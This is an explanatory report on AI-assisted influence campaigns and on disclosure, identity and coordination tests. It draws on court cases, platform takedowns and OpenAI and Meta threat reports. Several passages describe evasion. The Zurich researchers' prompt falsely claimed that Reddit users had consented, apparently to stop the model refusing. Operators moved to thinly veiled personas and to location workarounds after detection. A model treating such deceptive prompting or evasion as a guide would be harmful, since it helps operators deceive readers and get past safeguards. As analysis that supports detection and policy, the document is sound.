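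But the law mostly doesn't reach a contractor working from China, because it covers activities within the United States. And in February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under it only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments.

Platforms have labels of their own. X labels a bot account "Automated" and names the account that manages it if the owner turns the label on. Meta requires political advertisers to verify their identity and add a "paid for by" line. Since 2024 it has also required them to disclose realistic but misleading scenes made with AI or other digital tools. These rules depend on bot owners and advertisers coming forward and telling the truth.

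### How many senders comply

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many automated accounts on X carry the label. Evidence from other disclosure rules suggests that people often ignore them even when they have nothing sinister to hide. In a review of 576 influencers published in 2024, European consumer authorities found that 97 percent posted commercial content but only one in five consistently disclosed it as advertising. In the example of the 1,000 networks, compliance at that level made almost no difference to investigators. Unions, charities and parties might do better because they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, but lateness is common even among professionals. A 2016 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that 62 percent of the new foreign-agent registrations it sampled had arrived late.

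Platforms do not reliably catch people who fail to declare. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues studied 33.8 million advertisements. Facebook had to decide for itself whether undeclared advertisements were political. The political ones it missed outnumbered all those it flagged by 61 percent, and in the United States 55 percent of the flagged ones were not political. Facebook misjudged about 83 percent of the undeclared advertisements that it either flagged or should have flagged. Deciding whether an advertisement is political requires a content test, which is prone to such errors.

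Automatic marking, which does not depend on the sender's honesty, has had mixed results too. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms in 2025. Only about 30 percent of its 516 posts received the correct label, although the companies had promised to label such material. Marks in text are even easier to remove, because a sender can reword or retype the text.

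Covert operators are unlikely to comply with a disclosure rule, but the rule still gives platforms and prosecutors a reason to act against them without proving that any post was false. Platforms and prosecutors would still need other evidence to identify the operator. An operator can also comply in a way that tells readers nothing, for example by naming a front group on the "paid for by" line. To prevent this, the law would have to require the front group's funders to appear as well.

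### What labels do to readers

A disclosure helps readers only if it reaches them. A filing in the foreign-agent register is useful to journalists, but hardly any reader of a social media post will look it up. Under the Commission's guidelines, people must receive the information in a clear form by their first interaction or exposure. Terms and conditions, a web address or a machine-readable mark would not be enough on its own. Even a clear label may be lost when somebody copies the text or takes a screenshot. The guidelines do not treat platforms that merely carry other people's content as deployers, and only encourage them to preserve its labels.

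Even a visible label may not change what people think of the message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw a label saying that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

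This result suggests that AI labels do little to protect the public from persuasion, and that an honest campaign loses little by admitting that it used AI. The experiment is limited as evidence about influence operations, though. The word "expert" may have made the AI label sound reassuring, and the messages were open arguments, which can persuade regardless of who wrote them. A comment from an invented homeowner relies much more on readers believing that the homeowner exists, and the experiment did not test what happens when they learn otherwise.

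Other results are less favourable to honest users. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, even when it was true or written by a human. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling the headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole text without supervision. This assumption could hurt a charity whose staff had edited a machine's draft, and a more exact label, such as "drafted with AI and checked by our staff", might reduce the damage. The two studies can both be right, because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source.

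Labels that identify who controls a source seem more promising. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, tested labels on videos from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. A label disclosing the channel's Russian government funding reduced the effect of election misinformation in the video, but only when it was prominent enough to notice. This is a reason to prioritize disclosing the sponsor over disclosing the technology, at least where readers already have a view of the sponsor. A label naming an obscure consultancy would probably do less.

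### When disclosure burdens speech

American disclosure rules also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, argued that a general rule requiring bots to identify themselves would probably fail. The government has to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a significant interest. Consumer protection might justify labels on sales bots and election integrity might justify them on campaign bots, but no single interest covers every bot. They give the example of @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that published ideas for magical realist stories. A general rule would damage this harmless speech, because part of its charm was that readers could not be sure whether a person was writing it.

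Lawmakers can respond by limiting the disclosure requirement to elections or sales, as California did. But courts are more lenient towards rules on the manner of speech that apply regardless of subject, and a rule for election messages depends on the subject. The government then has to defend it as compelled speech, which is harder. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the Houston Law Review, instead proposes expanding the commercial part of California's law to cover political bots without appearing to single them out.

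Election disclosure rules have the best record in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on campaign advertisements because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking. That ruling is in tension with the Court's earlier protection of McIntyre's anonymous leaflets, but it concerned organisations that spend money on broadcast advertisements. A rule for large campaigns is therefore legally safer than one that applies to every individual.

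Lamo and Calo also argue that many harms from bots occur in the aggregate. Ten thousand bots can make a politician look popular or push a hashtag up the rankings even if each carries a label, because few people check individual followers. This is a strong argument against relying on the "automated" label alone, but it has less force if accounts must reveal that they are linked, or if platforms leave labelled accounts out of their popularity counts.

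Enforcement could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Lamo and Calo imagine an account that posts eccentric criticism of a local politician, who reports it as an undeclared bot. To clear the account, its owner may have to come forward and lose the anonymity that the Constitution protects. In 2019 they thought the problem was still manageable because a person could show they were human by holding a conversation, but language models can now do that too. Personhood credentials, which certify that someone is a real person without revealing who, could replace that test. The law would have to require prosecutors to accept them because, as Lamo and Calo point out, nothing stops a prosecutor from disregarding a private certificate.

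Finally, once every bot is labeled, platforms can easily block bots as a category, and so can foreign governments that dislike what some of them post. Lamo and Calo predicted that platforms might ban automated speech to avoid disputes about it. Meta and Google similarly stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in response to a law, although that law imposed duties on the companies directly.

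Lamo and Calo, who do not reject disclosure, recommend using existing law first and then writing rules for particular kinds of bots that cause particular harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* also warns that careless labelling rules could silence lawful human speakers, but it describes California's law as a possible template because it is so narrow. The narrow wording protects artists and anonymous critics, but it also exempts an operator who writes about electricity bills instead of an election.

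Calo and Lamo suggested in an opinion article for BuzzFeed News that governments might do better to hold platforms accountable, because they thought platforms were doing too little about automated speech. This is difficult for individual US states. California required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content, but in 2025 a federal court struck down significant parts of the law because federal law took precedence, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The EU has more room to act. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and the measures it lists include prominently marking realistic but false images, audio and video, but not written comments.

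## Campaigns with similar messages that were judged differently

Each of these tests rests on some idea of what makes a campaign wrong, and people who study influence operations have not settled on one. In *The Challenges of Countering Influence Operations*, Thomas, Thompson and Wanless (2020) write that a campaign can be a problem if its operators disguise their identities or aims, rely on false or misleading information, or harm their audience. The researchers argue that influence operations are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that a drive to get people to vote would count as one. Their own case study is hard to judge by any of the three features. An operation based in Israel ran 13 websites and spread their anti-Muslim articles through at least 19 social media pages. Most of the articles were slanted rather than plainly false, and the researchers could not tell whether the operators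 wanted political influence or advertising money. Platforms and governments sometimes also ask whether the sender has a right to take part, a test they apply mainly to foreign states.

This section compares these answers across six campaigns from 2017 to 2025. Most of the campaigns' messages would have been unremarkable from another sender. To keep the verdicts comparable, this section treats a content test as stopping only false or forbidden messages, and an identity test as stopping only accounts or signatures without a real, permitted person behind them.

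### Supporters on the payroll

In February 2020 Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. His campaign had hired about 500 people in California, at $2,500 a month, to post messages supporting him and to text their friends, according to The Times of Israel's *Twitter suspends 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts for ‘platform manipulation’* (2020). Several accounts posted the same sentence about Barbra Streisand singing "Mike's praises". On 21 February Twitter suspended about 70 accounts for platform manipulation and spam. Some bans were permanent, but other account owners could return once they proved they controlled their accounts. Twitter's rule covered paying others for artificial amplification "even if the people involved use only one account", as quoted in a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald.

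The Streisand post would have passed a content test, and an American candidate and his American employees would have passed an identity test. A coordination test would have flagged the identical posts. The results of a disclosure test would have varied by account. A spokeswoman told NBC News, in *Twitter suspends pro-Bloomberg accounts for violating manipulation and spam policies*, that the campaign asked its organisers to identify themselves on social media as working for it. An organiser who did so would have passed that test, even while posting the same text as the others.

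Twitter applied the same rule that September to teenagers in Arizona. Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, had enlisted them to support President Donald Trump online, and the marketing firm Rally Forge oversaw the work. At least some were paid to post from their own accounts and did not mention the connection, according to a Washington Post investigation excerpted by Election Law Blog. Some of the messages were false, including a claim that 28 million ballots had gone missing in four elections, as Stanley-Becker (2020) reported in *Turning Point Action enlists teenagers in ‘troll farm’ spreading coordinated pro-Trump messaging*. Twitter suspended at least 20 accounts. Turning Point Action's field director called the posts "sincere political activism conducted by real people".

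His defence may well describe the teenagers, but Rally Forge also ran accounts for people who did not exist. In October Facebook removed 202 accounts, 54 pages and 76 Instagram accounts and banned the firm, as Gleicher (2020) announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*. He said the reason was the fictitious accounts, not the politics. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) examined most of the network and found accounts in the real names of Arizona students alongside personas with computer-generated faces. In 2018 one persona, Raul Jimenez, posed as a democratic socialist who wanted to abolish the right to bear arms. In mid-2019 the same persona started praising trophy hunting, a cause of another Rally Forge client. The Stanford researchers suspect that the firm used left-wing and right-wing personas together to make hunting look popular with both parties.

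A content test might have removed the claim about missing ballots but would have left the hunting comments alone. The Stanford researchers described the vast majority of the network's content as fairly standard advocacy. An identity test would have caught Raul Jimenez but not the students. It would also have had trouble with what Gleicher called "thinly veiled personas", accounts under slight variations of their operators' own names. The firm adopted these after Facebook's software had caught most of its fakes. Tests for coordination and disclosure would have flagged both groups, because nobody reading the comments could have known that one firm was organising them.

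### Signatures without consent

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million public comments. Four years later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. A 19-year-old student in California had submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of the rules, and a source that investigators never identified had submitted another 1.6 million in favour. An industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million against them. The fake comments were therefore almost evenly split, with about 9.3 million for the rules and 8.5 million against.

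Broadband for America had hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers, to use gift cards and sweepstakes to persuade people to join the campaign. Nearly all of them made up the responses instead, Insurance Journal (2023) reports, and one used details from a data breach. One comment urging repeal bore the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had died seven years earlier, according to Law & Crime. In 2021 and 2023, six companies that had supplied the industry's comments agreed to pay a total of about $5 million. James did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, because she had no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud, but she criticised them for ignoring warning signs and hiding their involvement.

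The text of the comments was a poor guide to which were genuine, because a fabricated comment could match a sincere one word for word. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* found that only 6 percent of the comments were unique. The most common, with 2.8 million copies, came from a form that supporters of the rules had published on an open campaign website. Organisations that wanted repeal also published suggested wording, and Pew saw nothing inherently wrong with filing comments in bulk. It also noted that a third party could have submitted an organisation's text without its involvement.

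Varied wording did not show that comments were genuine either. Fortune (2017) reports that the data scientist Jeff Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates, many of them from legitimate mailing campaigns. The comments he judged fake looked more varied, because a program had swapped phrases such as "individual citizens" and "people like me" in a single template to make 1.3 million versions. A rule against repetition would have blocked the legitimate mailings and let these through. Those 1.3 million comments were about 7 percent of the number that James, who had the industry's internal documents, later classed as fake. Kao was looking for one pattern in the text, so the gap does not count against his method, but it does indicate how much an analysis of the text alone could miss.

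An identity test that checked each name and address against public records could have exposed many of the student's comments, which used invented names, but would have passed most of the industry's, because its suppliers used real people's names. Requiring a passport would have stopped both campaigns, but everyone else writing to the commission would have needed to show one too.

In 2025 the advocacy firm CiviClick delivered 20,000 emails to Southern California's air-quality regulator, a case that raises the same problem with weaker evidence. The regulator had proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, and targets for switching to electric ones. In June its board rejected the rules seven to five. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But almost 40 local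 governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

The agency contacted 172 of the people named in the emails, according to Canary Media. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message. If everyone who didn't reply had sent their email, 3 in 172 would be unauthorised, or about 350 of the 20,000. If the five who replied were typical, about 12,000 would be. The agency drew no conclusion, and no formal investigation had begun when Canary Media wrote about the case after the board's March 2026 meeting. Staff also noticed that several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address. The firm's system may simply have sent messages on behalf of its users, although the pattern looks suspicious.

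A coordination test would have flagged the CiviClick emails along with openly organised letters from both sides. Opponents of the rules circulated a *SCAQMD Sample Opposition Letter* that told people to fill in their own names and email it to the agency. The environmental group Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators* page urged people to write in support of the rules. Form letters like these are ordinary politics. A resident who signs one has adopted its argument, and the recipient can usually see that many people are using the same text.

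Under a disclosure test, the judgment would have depended on who paid. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, later took credit for the campaign in a trade magazine but did not answer the Los Angeles Times' question about its funding. Readers may learn who funded a message long after that information could have helped them judge it. In October 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported on the oil company's support for a group fighting a similar rule in the Bay Area. By then, regulators there had recommended a delay.

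### An announced imitation and a secret experiment

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. That same month, a chatbot called Dean.Bot talked with visitors to its website in the voice of Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Biden for the nomination. According to NY1 (2024), a political committee supporting Phillips commissioned the chatbot from Delphi, an AI start-up that built it on OpenAI's technology, and it carried a disclaimer saying it was an AI tool.

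OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and told Reuters that its rules disallowed political campaigning and "impersonating an individual without consent", Rappler reported. Delphi said it had misunderstood the terms. OpenAI's content rules barred the bot, but tests based on identity or process would have allowed it. The bot's backers and builder were known, it was a single voice, and the disclaimer told visitors what they were talking to. If Phillips had not agreed to the imitation, the disclaimer would have protected the visitors but not him.

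University of Zurich researchers tested whether AI could change people's minds by having chatbots comment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The bots posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

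The researchers then disclosed the experiment to the moderators. According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study, but Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) found that the researchers had not followed its recommendations. The university warned the lead researcher, promised stricter reviews, and said the results would not be published.

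A draft of those results, which iAfrica describes, reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users marked their view as changed. It also reported that no user had raised the possibility that AI was writing the comments, so readers did not work as a content test. The AI company might have had a better chance, because the instructions to the model contained more evidence than the comments did. But the instructions also falsely said that the Reddit users had given informed consent, probably to keep the model from refusing. An identity test would have approved a team from a respected university, although a limit on accounts per person would have hampered it. Software that looks for coordination would have found little, since each bot was answering a different person's argument. The campaign most clearly fails a disclosure test, and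 it also clearly broke the forum's own rule.

### The verdicts side by side

Two of the campaigns need two rows each because they mixed different methods:

| Campaign | Content | Identity | Coordination | Disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's paid organisers | Allow | Allow | Flag, but mostly real people | Allow those who named the campaign | Twitter suspended about 70 accounts |
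| Rally Forge's paid students | Stop false claims only | Allow | Flag, but real people | Stop | Twitter suspended at least 20 accounts |
| Rally Forge's invented people | Allow most | Stop | Stop | Stop | Facebook removed the network and banned the firm |
| Net neutrality: industry's suppliers | Allow | Allow on names; stop on documents | Stop | Stop | Six companies paid settlements |
| Net neutrality: the student | Allow | Stop | Stop | Stop | Attorney general classed the comments as fake |
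| Southern California emails | Allow | Allow on names | Flag, but unclear | Stop if the sponsor was hidden | Agency's check was inconclusive |
| Dean.Bot | Stop under OpenAI's rules | Allow | Allow | Allow | OpenAI suspended the developer |
| Zurich experiment | Allow | Allow the researchers; stop the personas | Stop, if detected | Stop | University warned the lead researcher |

The disclosure column matches the actual decisions most closely, and Dean.Bot is the clearest exception. But the verdicts depend on facts that investigators found only later. An official who received a comment under Kenneth Langsam's name could not have known that day that a lead generator had written it. Identity checks and software that detects coordination can raise an alarm earlier, but they also flag innocent people.

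### Which feature makes a campaign wrongful

Whether a message is false explains little about why similar campaigns were judged differently. A comment urging the repeal of a regulation is an opinion, and putting a dead man's name on it does not make the opinion false. A misleading claim also does not make the campaign behind it illegitimate. Opponents of the California rules called them a ban, which Legal Planet's *These SoCal Clean Air Rules are Being Smeared* (2025) called misleading. Customers could still have bought gas heaters, but the targets would have made 90 percent of sales electric by 2036, so "ban" exaggerated a real change. A gas company that says "ban" under its own name is making a bad argument that the other side can answer, and the answer would be the same whether or not the residents who signed the emails existed.

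Rules about who may take part explain even less of the difference in judgment, because no one behind these campaigns belonged to a barred group. Bloomberg had openly spent more than $364 million on advertising, and broadband companies could lobby the commission under their own names. Such rules matter more for state-backed operations, whose operators may be barred whatever methods they use, but they settle little in domestic politics. The Stanford researchers similarly found platform policies clear for foreign operations but fuzzy for American ones.

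A deceptive method explains more of the cases, although the audiences were wrong about different things. Readers of the Rally Forge comments overestimated how many independent people agreed with them. The Reddit users thought they were arguing with people, and were moved by made-up experiences. The teenagers' followers knew who was speaking but not that the speaker was being paid. In each case, the truth would have given the audience a reason to weigh the message differently. On this view, a real person who believes everything they post can still help to deceive others.

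Dean.Bot is the difficult case for the view that deception is the only wrong. Nobody who read its disclaimer was deceived, so on that view OpenAI punished a harmless campaign. The company could reply that it banned campaigning as a precaution, before anyone knew how such bots would affect elections. That is a reason for a company to be careful with its own product, but it doesn't show that the bot did anything wrong, and a lawmaker would need a better argument to ban such bots for everyone.

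OpenAI's other ground, impersonation without consent, is stronger because it concerns the person whose name or voice the campaign uses. Disclosure and consent are separate conditions, and a campaign can meet either without the other. If Broadband for America had put its name on every comment but its suppliers had still made up the signatures, the commission would have known who was paying, yet millions of people would still have "signed" statements they had never seen. If all 8.5 million had agreed to the use of their names but the industry had kept its funding secret, the commission would still have mistaken a paid recruitment drive for spontaneous support.

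None of the four tests fully captures consent. The wording is the same with or without it, and a name check passes because the person exists. Coordination software detects the same burst of messages either way. A strict document check would come closest, since it would require each person to take part. The direct method is to ask the named person before accepting the message, for instance by emailing them a link to click. The Federal Communications Commission's form was supposed to verify email addresses, but Pew could confirm this for only 3 percent of comments. Ten percent had no email address. A working check would exclude some honest people who never open the email, and a fabricator who controls the addresses could click the links himself. The five replies in California suggest that asking afterwards is worse. According to Axios's *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake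 comments* (2021), James's report also recommended that advocacy groups obtain consent before submitting anything in someone's name.

### Open disagreements

People who accept all of this still disagree about paid supporters who don't disclose the payment. Those who would allow their posts can argue that campaigns have always paid canvassers, and that a wage doesn't make a belief insincere. Most campaign workers probably support their candidate already. Critics can reply that a canvasser with a clipboard is obviously working for somebody, while a friend's post is persuasive because friends usually aren't paid. Facebook's and Twitter's rules also differed, since paid amplification from a genuine account could break Twitter's rule but not Facebook's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A sensible compromise would let paid supporters post as often as they like if they name their employer,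 as Bloomberg's campaign said it had asked them to do. It would not settle what to do when staff ignore that instruction.

Consent can also be weak. According to Law & Crime, about 80 percent of the industry's fake comments came from firms that used co-registration, in which people give their details in return for a reward. Rewards included discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement products". If the firms had done what they were hired to do, each person would have seen a request to join the campaign next to the offer and agreed to it. Some people would accept that as consent, since the request was there to read. Others would say that someone who wants a free trial has not formed a view on telecoms regulation, and that the number of such comments measures only the offer's popularity.

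People also disagree about whether a worthy purpose can excuse a campaign. The exception that Malkamäki and colleagues make for people hiding from totalitarian governments would not cover the Zurich bots, because they posed as other people. The researchers could answer that covert operators already do this without telling anyone, and that a warning about persuasive bots needs evidence from a real forum. But the forum's members had not agreed to be test subjects, and some may have confided in a bot posing as an assault survivor. The researchers could have asked volunteers to debate in a closed forum and told them that some participants might be bots, though this would have been less realistic.

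Responsibility is also unsettled when a client hires someone else to do the deceiving. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* (2020) observes that an agency can give its client plausible deniability. Facebook banned Rally Forge but announced no ban on its client, Turning Point USA, and the broadband companies avoided liability because investigators could not show that they knew about the deception. Requiring proof of knowledge protects an honest charity whose contractor cheats, but it also rewards clients for not asking how a supplier found millions of supporters so cheaply. A compromise would be to require clients to check a sample of the signatures before submitting them. A client that had phoned a few hundred of the people on its list in 2017 would quickly have discovered the deception.

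## How real operations were found and how they hid

New York's attorney general could count the fake net neutrality comments because her investigators had the industry's internal documents. Outsiders almost never get that kind of access to a covert operation run from Russia, China or Iran. The public learns about such operations mostly from the AI companies and platforms that remove them. Their reports from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare what exposed each operation with the checks it had already evaded.

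OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four covert operations. OpenAI described two others in June, one in August and two in October, the last two in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Anthropic described another in April 2025, a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for paying clients. OpenAI rates most of its cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for an operation that stays on one platform, to 6. A 4 means the material got into mainstream media.

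| Operation | Reported by | Published evidence | What it got past | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona service for paying clients | Anthropic, April 2025 | Instructions for running the personas | A ban by OpenAI the year before | No viral posts |
| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader | OpenAI, February 2026 | Posting instructions; locations of page managers | Editors in Argentina | 4 |
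| "No Bell", praising Russia in Africa | OpenAI, February 2026 | Lead from Meta; an expert who left no trace | Editors in Africa | 4 |
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian channel Rybar | OpenAI, February 2026 | One prompt's tweets on six accounts | Readers who saw no link to Rybar | 3 |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | OpenAI, February 2026 | Status reports pasted into ChatGPT | The model's refusal to help | Very little engagement found |
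| Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI, June 2026 | Uploaded work reports | Location block | Little engagement |
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | OpenAI, June 2026 | Prompts; accounts quoting the same post | Location block | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia | OpenAI, August 2026 | AI-written promotion; copied articles | Location block | 3 |
| "Dark Clark", Russians in Latin America | OpenAI, October 2026 | Reports to a superior | Location block; its own local staff | 5 |
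| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | OpenAI, October 2026 | Pitches from invented journalists | Location block; editors | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

The evidence a company publishes may differ from what first prompted its investigation. OpenAI says it started looking into No Bell after a lead from Meta, and that the Burke Institute case began with AI-generated social media posts. For most of the other cases, it describes only what it found once it was investigating.

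### The operators' paperwork

Many operators used ChatGPT for office work, and those requests often revealed more about their operations than their propaganda did. Trolling Stone supported Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. One of its users, in Pakistan, asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Dark Clark's operators mainly wanted help with reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. A classifier that looked only for propaganda would have had little to flag.

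Such paperwork can also mislead investigators. The Dark Clark operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept their claims without checking them. One claim was about a May 2026 email that appeared to come from education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation 5, its highest rating so far.

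Tech and Tariffs is the case in which coordination mattered most. Its operators used ChatGPT to write comments criticising American technology policy. OpenAI also noticed a set of X accounts falsely claiming that thieves had taken their ChatGPT data, although none of those accounts seemed to have posted text from its models. Accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all independently. OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to one operation. Some images also appeared in an older Chinese campaign, but OpenAI considered this overlap too weak to establish a link.

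### A refusal and what followed

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included negative comments, complaints from invented foreign residents and fake accounts stirring up anger about the cost of living. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

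OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, with memes that its own models did not appear to have made. In other reports, the user mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran on their own equipment, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The refusal therefore probably delayed the operators at most. The campaign was limited instead by how few people saw it. Most of the tweets OpenAI found got no engagement, the YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

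The episode also shows a drawback of the usual advice to ban offenders quickly. If OpenAI had closed the account as soon as the model refused, it would probably not have learned that the campaign went ahead. But a company that leaves an account open to watch it also keeps helping the account's owner with everything the model doesn't refuse.

### One prompt, six audiences

Fish Food comes close to a natural experiment on how much a tweet's text affects its reach. A user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the tweets.

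Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording was not identical, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to style. It suggests that an AI company's content filter removes content operators can easily replace, while accounts with large audiences are much scarcer. None of the accounts had declared a connection with Rybar, and OpenAI could not establish how the text had reached them.

View counts do not show that anyone changed their mind, and the Breakout Scale measures only how far material travels. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

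### False fronts and real editors

The most far-reaching operations in the table mostly relied on organisations and outlets rather than large numbers of fake accounts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that placed material in real media tended to spread further than those that depended on fake accounts.

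Dark Clark's front was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operation recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was research these employees had done in good faith. They would have passed any identity test, because they were real residents using their own names, and their honest research would have passed a content test. The only problem was the hidden control from Russia, which the employees could not have disclosed because they did not know about it.

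Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

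The Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel, used the names of real academics to appear credible. In July 2026 its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article on migration policy carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The operators had asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian, but an article on their website called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

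Simple checks of sources' claims about themselves would have caught some of these fronts. No Bell published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database, and his photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in Saint Petersburg. At least 53 articles appeared under his name. In Trolling Stone, several Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets had managers in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and anyone could see those locations in the pages' information panels.

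### The networks that Meta removed

Meta's latest figures are in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which was published in August and mostly covers the first half of the year. It describes nine separate networks and three more linked to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign. The twelve networks had 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts in total, not counting pages and groups. An Israeli influence-for-hire network had 1,259 of these, nearly three-quarters, and half of the networks had 34 or fewer.

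Networks this small are hard to find from timing alone. Under Iannucci and colleagues' formula, their fast tests could find 34 accounts hidden among a million only if the average pair scored about 30 points above chance. A pair whose synchrony had a 5 percent probability of arising by chance would score about 2 points above. The task is even harder on Facebook and Instagram, which have far more than a million accounts. Meta's investigators probably relied on links between devices, payments or internet addresses, but they don't disclose which.

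The Israeli network was much more visible. It created pages and accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in several countries, then used clusters of automated accounts to comment on them with AI-written text. Operators based in Ukraine and Bulgaria were also exposed, partly because different accounts posted the same material in quick succession. The quieter networks avoided this. One from Iran had 35 accounts posing as American students, activists and designers, and about 79,400 people followed its Instagram accounts. Its operators used only American and Canadian internet addresses.

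Meta explains how it found four of the nine operations but not the other five. It found three through its own investigations and the Burke Institute's accounts after a tip from OpenAI. In the Burke Institute case, Meta removed 24 accounts and pages, with about 200 followers on each service. The institute claimed to be Israeli but paid for advertising in an odd mixture of dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

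All of the networks used generative AI, for purposes ranging from profile photographs to automated commenting. Meta nevertheless concludes that behavioural detection still works, because the networks it removed were found through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the report could not include networks that those methods missed.

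Doppelganger illustrates how operators respond when detection works. Meta says its software usually blocks the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them. In late January 2026 the campaign stopped for more than a month. It returned in March, using the same methods to target Hungary before the election there. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it also set up smaller and more varied campaigns for other countries. Meta judges that enforcement makes operations more expensive but rarely ends them.

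### Borrowed, bought and stolen identities

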